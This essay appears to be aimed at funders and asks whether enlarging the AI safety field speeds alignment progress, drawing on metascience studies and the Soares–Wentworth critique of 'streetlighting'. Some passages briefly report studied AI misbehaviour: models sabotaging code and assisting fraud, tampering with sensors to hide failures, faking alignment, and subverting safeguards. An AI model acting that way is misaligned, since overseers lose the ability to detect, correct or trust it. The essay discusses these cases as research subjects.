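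Opinions on the state of alignment differ widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because he believed current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a guess that the work is 10 to 20 percent done. These are individual views, but they are too far apart to come from a shared way of measuring progress.

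Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organises about 800 links by research agenda. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists in most of the subjects, and the review mainly captures work that is easy to describe in a paper. Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the agendas, paid for the review.

The review also includes guesses about which core problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. Its *Orthodox Problems* page links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, and six to the difficulty of building a system that accepts being shut down or changed. These figures show where researchers are working but don't measure their progress. The list of problems comes from a 2023 post by David Dalrymple. According to Transformer, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent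 to 5–8 percent in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers a wider range of work, including how to define what a system should do, how to build it, and how to verify that it works as specified. It is easier to agree that all of these deserve research than to agree on which methods will succeed.

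### Two readings of the record

An optimist can point out that alignment researchers now correct their field's mistakes by testing popular methods against simple alternatives, repeating surprising experiments and publishing failures. They can also measure many kinds of bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods for ten alignment failures, including deception and jailbreaks, and the best methods significantly reduced all ten on public tests. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) suggests that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes.

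There are still reasons to question how much this work adds up to. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the work on automated researchers that such tests are only proxies for real misalignment, and that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further training. New failures also keep appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

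The main research agendas also start from opposing assumptions. According to Arb Research, the case for gradually improving today's models assumes that it is hard for them to start being deceptive, while research on AI control assumes that models may already be trying to subvert their safeguards. Backing both is sensible because either assumption could be wrong, but a success for one agenda may look irrelevant to supporters of the other.

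Alignment research gives good reason for optimism about questions that experiments on current models can settle. Researchers have found that linear probes outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one important task, that narrow training can have broad effects, and that some data monitors miss harmful training data. There is more reason for scepticism than optimism about future systems, because the field has not agreed on which results would show that a much more capable model is safe.

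Smith and colleagues connected the two by reasoning that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They then looked for an example. Before renewing a grant for any agenda, a funder could likewise ask what the method should be able to do by now and which simpler method it has to beat.

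## Do larger research fields make faster progress?

Funders who pay to enlarge a field expect more researchers to settle more questions. Studies of other sciences only partly support this. They suggest that additional researchers often achieve less than earlier ones did, although researchers in a larger field may still learn more in total. Most of these studies cover fields far larger than AI safety.

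### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined a range of industries, products and firms using a simple equation:

growth rate of ideas = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research effort has risen substantially, while research productivity has fallen sharply. In computer chips, for example, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, or grown about 41 percent a year. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If 1,000 researchers were enough then (an invented figure), the industry now needs more than 18,000, and each thousand contributes just over 2 percentage points of growth instead of 41. The productivity of chip research has halved roughly once a decade.

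The extra researchers did speed up progress, since at today's productivity the original 1,000 would need about 30 years to double the density of a chip. The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. A doubling now adds far more transistors than it did in 1971, so the number of transistors added per researcher has risen enormously.

Returns from adding researchers can fall because the remaining problems are harder or because researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists sometimes allow for duplication by replacing the number of researchers, S, with S^λ, where λ is less than 1. If λ is 0.75, doubling the researchers speeds up a field by 68 percent instead of 100. A funder can reduce duplication by helping teams share plans and results, but that won't make the remaining problems easier.

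Nobody can do the chip calculation for AI safety. Funders can estimate the number of researchers, but they have no measure of progress comparable to chip density to divide by that number.

### Too many papers to read

Chu and Evans argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that a field can grow so large that its progress slows. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors have less reason to try something unfamiliar. When many new ideas appear at once, none gets enough attention to build up a following.

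Chu and Evans examined how citation patterns change as fields grow, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year as fields grew. Across all subjects, the predicted correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

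They also looked at how often papers disrupted earlier work, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper without citing the work it built on. The last column of the table multiplies their percentages by the number of papers.

| Papers in the field that year | Papers that disrupted more than they developed | Papers in the top 5 percent for disruption | Number of top papers this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
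| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

By this measure, a field with a hundred times as many papers produces more highly disruptive ones, but only about seven times as many. The bigger problem may be that readers have to find the 600 highly disruptive papers among 100,000.

Chu and Evans found an effect of field size beyond the effect of time, but they couldn't rule out other causes. They also acknowledge that a field can advance while its most-cited papers stay the same. In molecular biology, which hardly anyone would call stagnant, a 1976 paper has been the most cited every year since 1982.

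### Can citations measure disruption?

The standard disruption index gives each paper a score between −1 and 1:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced earlier models. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it made the theorems it used more valuable. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

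In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) calculated the index for 25 million papers. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell by 92 to 100 percent, depending on the area of science. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant, even though scientists were publishing far more. If both results were right, decades of growth in science would have hardly increased the number of breakthroughs of this kind.

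Critics traced most of the decline to faulty records. A paper with no recorded references has no B or R, so it scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such records were more common in the early years. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 had references the database had missed. When they removed papers with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared.

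Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research. That fifth included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, none of which would be expected to cite earlier studies. After excluding every work without references, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points.

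*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. By then the critique's title was more cautious, saying only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, still says that almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected, but adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

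A longer reference list can also lower a study's score on the index, even when its records are accurate. Suppose 10 later papers cite a study but none of its references, 5 cite both the study and at least one of its references, and 35 cite only the references. Its score is (10 − 5)/50, or 0.1. If the study had listed more references, 4 of the 10 papers might also cite one of the added references, and another 50 papers might cite only those references. The score would then be (6 − 9)/100, or −0.03, although the study's findings are the same.

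The growth of reference lists over the decades could explain part of the remaining decline. Park and colleagues adjusted for changing citation practices and also found a decline in the variety of words in papers' titles, which doesn't depend on citations. Some decline in disruptiveness therefore remains plausible, but a funder shouldn't rely on the original figure of 92 to 100 percent. The disruption figures from Chu and Evans use the same index and deserve similar caution, but their findings on how citations concentrate don't depend on it.

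### Large teams and small ones

A field can grow by adding teams or by making its teams larger. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), a preprint of a study that *Nature* published in 2019, compared small and large teams using more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent for citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent for disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist and accounted for the papers' content.

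Wu and colleagues recommended that funders support small teams, but money alone might not help. They found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers that credited major government agencies for funding. Reviewers may have chosen safer projects, or the teams may have felt bound to the plans in their proposals.

The main finding is now in serious doubt. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams cite more references, which lowers their scores on the standard disruption index. When they randomly deleted references until teams of all sizes had reference lists of similar length, larger teams scored higher. They then built a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, the average score rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams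 of ten or more.

The new index is much better at identifying work that won a Nobel Prize or similar recognition. But it also tends to favour papers that attract more citations than their references do, and large teams' papers attract more citations in general, so part of large teams' advantage could be popularity. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding people to a team makes its work more disruptive. Until researchers agree on a measure of disruption, a funder who wants disruptive work has no good reason to prefer large or small teams.

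### When a leading scientist dies

A field's ability to use new people may depend on who already leads it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields that had lost one of these scientists with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientist was still alive.

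| Papers in the subfield | Change after the death, relative to the comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | Down 20.7 percent |
| By everyone else | Up 8.6 percent |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1 percent of papers | Up about 38 percent |

Total output changed little, but the subfields moved in new directions. Most of the new papers came from people who had worked in other areas, and the growth was mainly in papers that didn't cite the star. These outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a star, rather than because the stars controlled money or journals. They also entered less often when the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

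This design is stronger than a comparison of large and small fields, because a death changes a subfield's leadership for reasons usually unrelated to its research. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to sciences that are organised differently.

The study may be relevant to how AI safety recruits. In programs such as MATS, established researchers choose and supervise the newcomers, who are therefore more like the star's collaborators in the study than like the outsiders. This teaches research skills efficiently, but a funder that also wants new directions could reserve some grants for experienced people from other subjects who have never worked with the field's leaders.

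### Which findings apply to a small field?

Between about 1,100 and a few thousand people work in AI safety. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, according to Azoulay and colleagues.

| Finding | Where researchers found it | Relevance to AI safety now |
|---|---|---|
| Each researcher adds less | Industries and products with a measurable output | Plausible as the easier problems run out, but nobody can measure it |
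| Established papers crowd out new ones | Mainly fields with 10,000 or more papers a year | Limited, but likely to grow |
| Outsiders avoid a star's subject | Life-science subfields with an average of 76 papers | The closest match in size, though the research is different |
| Small teams disrupt more | Papers from nearly all of science | Too disputed to use |
| Research is becoming less disruptive | Six decades of science as a whole | Little, since some studies find the opposite in young fields, including AI |

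Crowding could become a problem fairly soon. Three leading machine learning conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, twice as many as the year before. If the number kept doubling every year, it would pass 10,000 in 2029. Safety researchers also have to follow machine learning in general, and the same conferences accepted over 12,000 papers in 2025.

For now, growth probably helps. In the supplement to their paper, Chu and Evans suggest that a small, new field may try various approaches until its members settle on a productive set of ideas, which then supports further growth. Researchers in a young field can build on such a canon, even though it holds back a very large field.

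*Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) mapped who wrote papers with whom in eight fields, including quantum computing, carbon nanotubes and prion research. The successful fields began as small, separate groups of coauthors, and as they developed, most researchers became part of one large connected network. Cold fusion, which the paper included as an example of failed science, apparently never formed such a network.

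A connected network is a useful sign, but, as with Sloan's microbe researchers, it doesn't show what caused the progress. Researchers may start working together because someone has discovered a technique they can all use.

The argument for growth is simpler in the smallest subjects. The 2025 headcount listed only 11 full-time equivalents at organisations focused on AI control. With so few specialists, when a result needs checking, it is hard to find a capable team that did not help produce it. Ten more people could make a large difference there by forming an independent group, but a much smaller one by joining existing groups. Whether growth helps with alignment's hardest problems is a separate dispute.

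### When AI systems do some of the research

All these studies assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true, particularly in AI research itself. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate varied by type of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

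METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the length of task models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

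Counting a field's staff leaves out the work done by AI. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. Two safety groups with 20 researchers each could therefore differ greatly in how much research they can do if only one can afford that much AI.

But agents don't speed up every part of research equally. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of people's time, with 60 spent on writing code and running experiments and 40 on choosing the question and checking the results. If agents cut the 60 hours to 6, the project takes 46 hours, so the group can do about 2.2 times as many projects. If the agents' work needs another 20 hours of checking, the gain falls to about 1.5 times. Even if agents cut the 60 hours to zero and their work needed no extra checking, the gain would be 2.5 times, because the other 40 hours would remain.

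The time spent checking agents' work matters especially in alignment. OpenAI's 46 percent figure covers tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and METR's longest tasks have checkable answers. Many alignment questions don't have answers that someone can check, so agents' mistakes on them could easily go unnoticed.

Funders could therefore report three other quantities alongside headcount:

- **Compute**, meaning the computing power a group uses for research, including what its agents use. It is best to report the amount as well as the cost, because prices change. A rise in compute still shows only that the group has put more in.
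- **Senior attention**, meaning the hours that experienced researchers spend choosing questions, supervising and checking results. A funder could ask for a rough estimate twice a year. If a group doubles its projects while these hours stay the same, each project gets half as much scrutiny.
- **Verified results**, meaning findings that a separate team has reproduced or tested in another convincing way. This is the only one of the three that measures what came out of the research.

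Suppose a group produces 40 results a year and other teams verify 20 of them. With agents, it produces 400 and other teams verify 30. Output has risen tenfold but verified results by only half, and the number of unverified results has grown from 20 to 370. Some of those 370 may be excellent, but readers couldn't easily tell which. Agents could therefore bring the crowding that Chu and Evans describe to a field that still has only a few thousand people. A funder may then gain more by paying experienced researchers to check existing results than by paying for another hundred people, or another thousand agents, to produce new ones.

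## Do more alignment researchers help if the hard problems go unaddressed?

Another hundred researchers would achieve little if they all worked on problems that don't affect how advanced AI turns out. Two alignment researchers think much of the field's growth has been of this kind. Nate Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), went through about a dozen plans and found that few of them addressed the problem he considered central. John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), put more of the blame on how the field recruits and rewards people. Their combined argument runs as follows:

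1. A few hard problems will decide whether people can keep very capable AI systems under control.
2. Most newcomers drift towards easier problems.
3. Funders, employers and colleagues reward them for doing so.
4. Adding people to the field therefore adds little to the work that matters.

Wentworth calls the drift "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there.

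### Which problems are the hard ones?

Soares worries most about what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects an AI system to become capable in many areas fairly suddenly, and thinks its abilities will carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour will. He compares this to human evolution. As *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* explains, the sex drive was a good way to get people to reproduce until they became clever enough to invent condoms.

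In a companion post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argues that aiming a very capable system at any goal is harder than choosing the goal. His test case is an AI that would reliably make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is much easier to define than honesty or human welfare, but he thinks nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at making it after a sharp left turn.

Soares applies the same test to other people's plans, such as training AI systems to be truthful and then asking them whether they are plotting anything. He replies that truthfulness would have to persist through the turn, and that the plan includes no explanation of how it would. He supports interpretability research, but thinks it would solve the central problem only if the tools still worked after the turn, the system happened to be easy to redirect, and researchers understood the system well enough to do so.

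Wentworth's main example is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. A system that can tamper with the sensors people use to check its work can hide its failures, so people can't correct them or train the system to stop. Wentworth thinks the core of the problem is how to manage without trustworthy sensors. He takes it as given that most researchers avoid such problems, and refers readers to Soares and to his own earlier posts.

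The two sceptics would sort the field's research slightly differently. Soares lists a plan for solving eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) among those that miss the hard problem, because he expects that the tool for reading the system's knowledge would either stop working at the sharp left turn or need to be aligned itself.

Paul Christiano disputes the first premise more directly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to a list of arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose view is similar to Soares's. Christiano sees no reason why training methods would have to keep working through one drastic jump in intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from earlier experiments. For example, they can already study whether models change their behaviour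 to look more aligned than they are.

Christiano counts at least ten hard problems in a report on ELK from ARC, his research organisation, and considers them as serious as the 20 or so technical difficulties on Yudkowsky's list. About half overlap with Yudkowsky's, and he thinks the other half are, if anything, more important. One problem in the report is that an AI trained on human judgements may learn to predict what people would say, including their mistakes, instead of reporting what is true.

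The dispute about sudden change is still unresolved. Geoffrey Irving, who now runs the largest new organisation for alignment theory, expects a "phase shift" as models surpass human intelligence, according to Reed (2026).

Counting researchers can't settle whether the hard problems are being neglected while people disagree about which problems those are. On McAleese's 2025 lists, about 8 of the 600 technical full-time equivalents were at groups working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents. If only those 8 work on the hard problems, the share is about 1 percent. Including the 120 or so at interpretability groups raises it to 21 percent.

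Experiments may not settle the disagreement soon either. Soares complains that people expect to change their minds later if he is right, even though his theory doesn't predict that they will get much more warning than they already have. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that anyone who claims good intuitions about AI should be able to make better predictions than people who lack them, and he offered to compete. That is a fair test of the intuitions, but a theory about what happens after a sudden change could be right about the change and still predict events before it no better than rival theories.

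### Do newcomers avoid them?

Wentworth describes an imaginary researcher, Carol, who starts working on ELK. She notices the problem of sensor tampering, wonders for a few seconds how to manage without the sensors, and sees nowhere to start. So she goes back to something easier. She may tell herself that an easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether her work helps, because her friends treat it as useful.

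One reader of *The Field of AI Alignment* asked whether researchers really avoid the hard problems, since people in the field win respect for pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that they do, and that people openly admitted it five years earlier. A third, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years, said the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable work. Christiano also thinks many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate to whatever is most tractable. His view is better evidence than these readers' impressions because he disagrees with the sceptics about so much else.

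Wentworth's explanation of who these newcomers are is weaker. He blames student clubs in the effective altruism movement for recruiting "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools". He thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a physics PhD. A commenter with MATS's figures replied that only about 20 percent of its fellows in the last four or so programs were undergraduates, and that student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants. About half of those accepted were working professionals. MATS is only one program, and its fellows could still choose easy problems, but its figures don't fit a field that recruits mostly from student clubs.

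Other critics think much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible. A problem that nobody can start on takes up years of work, and researchers often solve a hard problem by first solving a simpler version. One commenter guessed that stubbornness had done as much harm as streetlighting, and pointed to leading researchers from 2018 whose agendas had made little progress since.

### Does alignment need theory first?

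Some defenders of experiments go further and argue that work on the supposedly hard problems is less useful than experiments. One reader of Wentworth's post called theoretical research on agents "a castle in the clouds" because it relied on loose analogies and on assumptions such as unlimited computing power. This reader thought alignment became a serious subject only when people began to experiment on real models. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* similarly argues that nearly all progress in deep learning came from trial and error, and that progress in alignment probably will too.

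Another reader objected that every science studies idealised limits, and that machine learning has its own theorems about networks of unlimited size. The history is also less helpful than it looks, because developers could try many designs for a language model without a bad one doing lasting damage, while the sceptics are worried about a failure that people can't recover from. Christiano accepts part of this, writing that companies will probably be able to sell useful AI products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it in time.

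Wentworth reasonably suggests judging experimental work by whether its results will still matter once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and much else about AI has changed. He applied this test less harshly to interpretability than his post might suggest. He wrote in the comments that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. His complaint is about the speed of progress, which more people might increase.

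### Who gets rewarded?

In Wentworth's account of incentives, two new researchers each get a short grant. Alice works on ELK (eliciting latent knowledge) for a few months, learns why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer. He has small results to show, so funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up doing work like Bob's.

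Bob's work may still be useful, and Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. But if he is right about the selection, a research topic's popularity is poor evidence of its value. Counting papers would also credit Bob's work and miss Alice's, although what she learned could save the next person several months. One commenter suggested that people in her position should publish their failures. A funder could support this at little cost by asking for a few pages on what the researcher tried and why it didn't work.

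Wentworth sees similar pressure at AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who consults two safety experts and adopts the views of the one who seems less opposed to racing ahead. One reader, reviewing the post about a year later, disliked most of it but agreed that companies have a real incentive to believe alignment is easy. Another reviewer found the post insightful, including on recruitment, but thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity without aiming at one big problem.

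A field can also make fast progress while most of its work is useless. A commenter cited AI itself, saying that at least 90 percent of the papers at a big conference do nothing to advance general intelligence. For years, experts on language dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching, but they kept improving. Wentworth answered that bad work is tolerable until it becomes the most admired work in the field. The commenter replied that many academics had disliked GPT-2, the 2019 language model, and hardly noticed an important early paper on how models improve with size. Their reaction gives some hope for neglected alignment research, but it also supports Wentworth's point that popularity is a bad guide to quality.

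Rewarding the neglected work is difficult too. Another commenter pointed out that if good research on hard problems can go years without visible results, a funder will struggle to tell a researcher who will make a major breakthrough from one who is stuck.

### When does doubling the field help?

A small model shows how much of the argument depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that

contributors = N × s × p

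where N is the number of researchers, s is the share who work on the hard part, and p is the chance that each of them can contribute to it. With 1,000 researchers, a share of 5 percent and a chance of 20 percent, 50 people try and 10 contribute. All these figures are invented.

| What changes | Calculation | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 × 5% × 20% | 10 |
| The field doubles, and newcomers are like the present researchers | 2,000 × 5% × 20% | 20 |
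| The field doubles, but all newcomers do easier work | 2,000 × 2.5% × 20% | 10 |
| The field doubles, and 50 newcomers try the hard part but can't contribute | 2,000 × 5% × 10% | 10 |
| The field doubles, all newcomers do easier work, and the contributors spend 30% of their time mentoring them | 2,000 × 2.5% × 20% × 70% | 7 |
| The field stays the same size, but 50 researchers switch to the hard part | 1,000 × 10% × 20% | 20 |

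In this example, persuading 50 people to switch achieves as much as recruiting 1,000. In practice, the 50 might be less suited to the work than the people who chose it, and if only one in ten could contribute, the total would be 15.

The third row assumes that easier work never helps with the hard part, which defenders of experiments deny. If one in 100 of the 1,000 newcomers found something that helped, that would add 10 contributors, as many as in the second row. With these numbers, the sceptical conclusion holds only if the true share is well below one in 100.

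Mentoring can also increase the total work done on the hard part. Suppose the ten contributors spend 30 percent of their time for two years training three people who then join them. They give up six years of work in total, and the new people then add three years of work annually, making up the loss by the end of the fourth year. If the decisive AI systems arrive after three years, the training has taken more research time than it added. A funder who expects transformative AI very soon therefore has a reason to protect senior researchers' time, while one who expects it in 15 years should want them to teach.

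Soares thinks the number of researchers matters. He regretted that only three to six people were doing certain kinds of theoretical work and thought that fifty might make a breakthrough. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas that addressed the central problem, he would start to think the odds were favourable. In 2022 he feared "death by problem not assailed", meaning that the central problem would go unaddressed.

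His condition that the agendas be unrelated matters a great deal. If each agenda independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 4 percent with four agendas and about 39 percent with fifty. Suppose instead that all fifty depend on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being true, and that each has a 10 percent chance of success if the assumption is true. Each agenda still has a 1 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is only about 10 percent. A funder who hires fifty students of the same mentor may be much closer to the second case.

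### What employers say they lack

The best recent evidence on mentors comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS program. In the last quarter of 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others as the main bottleneck for technical organisations. Even when money is available, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, which makes it hard for promising juniors to get a first job.

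The interviews also covered the types of researcher that employers want:

- **Iterators** quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda. Employers want them most at present.
- **Connectors** create new research agendas. Most of the technical organisations expected them to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experimental work.
- **Amplifiers** manage projects and help researchers work together. Demand for them is growing.

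The current preference for Iterators fits the sceptics' third premise, since someone who wants a job has good reason to learn to produce results on an existing agenda. But MATS Research didn't ask whether those agendas address the hard problems, so the interviews can't show that employers are rewarding the wrong work.

AI may make the shortage of mentors worse. Interviewees reported that experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept code that someone then has to rewrite. Employers expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If a field stopped training juniors for this reason, it would eventually run out of senior people.

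MATS Research calls its report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It chose the organisations it covered, and as a training program it benefits if funders conclude that the field needs better ways to develop people. It also hadn't formally checked the accuracy of its similar 2024 report. Employers didn't all describe the same problem. Some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't get their own management to approve the positions.

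A funder could check for a shortage of supervisors by asking each grantee how many people its senior researchers supervise and how many more they could take on. If most have spare capacity, more training places make sense. If not, a grant that frees an experienced researcher from administration could do more than a grant for ten new fellows.

### Paying for theory

Funders have begun to put large sums into theoretical work. In July 2026, a month after it launched, Irving's nonprofit Resolution (originally called Sequent) announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It brings together researchers from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, and from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

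Before anyone builds a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can test. This is close to Soares's problem. One approach is to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough training and data. Resolution plans to prove this under simplifying assumptions, though it doesn't expect to prove it for neural networks themselves. It then plans to use experiments to bring real training closer to the conditions of the proof. It describes its projects as a portfolio of bets that could all fail.

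Resolution shares some of Wentworth's worries about incentives. It argues that safety research inside AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", mostly experimental, and that researchers who join a company to try something different get drawn into more urgent work. It also counts evidence that alignment is hard as a useful result, so someone like Alice could keep her job there.

But Irving is known partly for his work on debate, and Resolution plans to continue it. Bob, Wentworth's example of a researcher making no progress on what matters, also works on debate. The largest grant for alignment theory will therefore pay partly for work that one of the best-known advocates of tackling the field's hard problems considers easy. Coefficient Giving can't satisfy every sceptic by funding theory in general, because the sceptics care about particular problems.

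The grant will also test the mentoring part of the model. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years, or 7 to 13 percent of McAleese's technical total for 2025. Many will come from other safety groups, so the field will gain fewer people than that. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. It doesn't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and says this could reduce opportunities for them. Concentrating experts may still be worthwhile if together they solve problems they couldn't have solved apart.

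Coefficient Giving's other recent funding for theory brings in people from outside the field. An initial $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The plan looks like Wentworth's advice to recruit people with much stronger technical backgrounds, though he specifically wanted physicists and doubted that doctorates in most other subjects gave the same general skill. Mathematicians could also drift towards the safety questions that produce the neatest theorems. The institute could guard against this by having them spend time with people who build AI systems before they choose a problem.

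OpenAI has committed a smaller amount, $7.5 million, to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company wants to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading AI companies.

The terms of the Resolution grant show how hard it is to pay for progress on these problems. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Those conditions make sense for a new organisation, but Resolution could meet them without settling any question about alignment.

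Resolution is preparing to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million if it can show that its approach works. Before that round, donors could ask Soares, Christiano and an experimentalist to each write down a result that would convince them that Resolution had made progress on a hard problem. If at least two of them named the same result, Resolution would have a target that people with opposing views had agreed on in advance.
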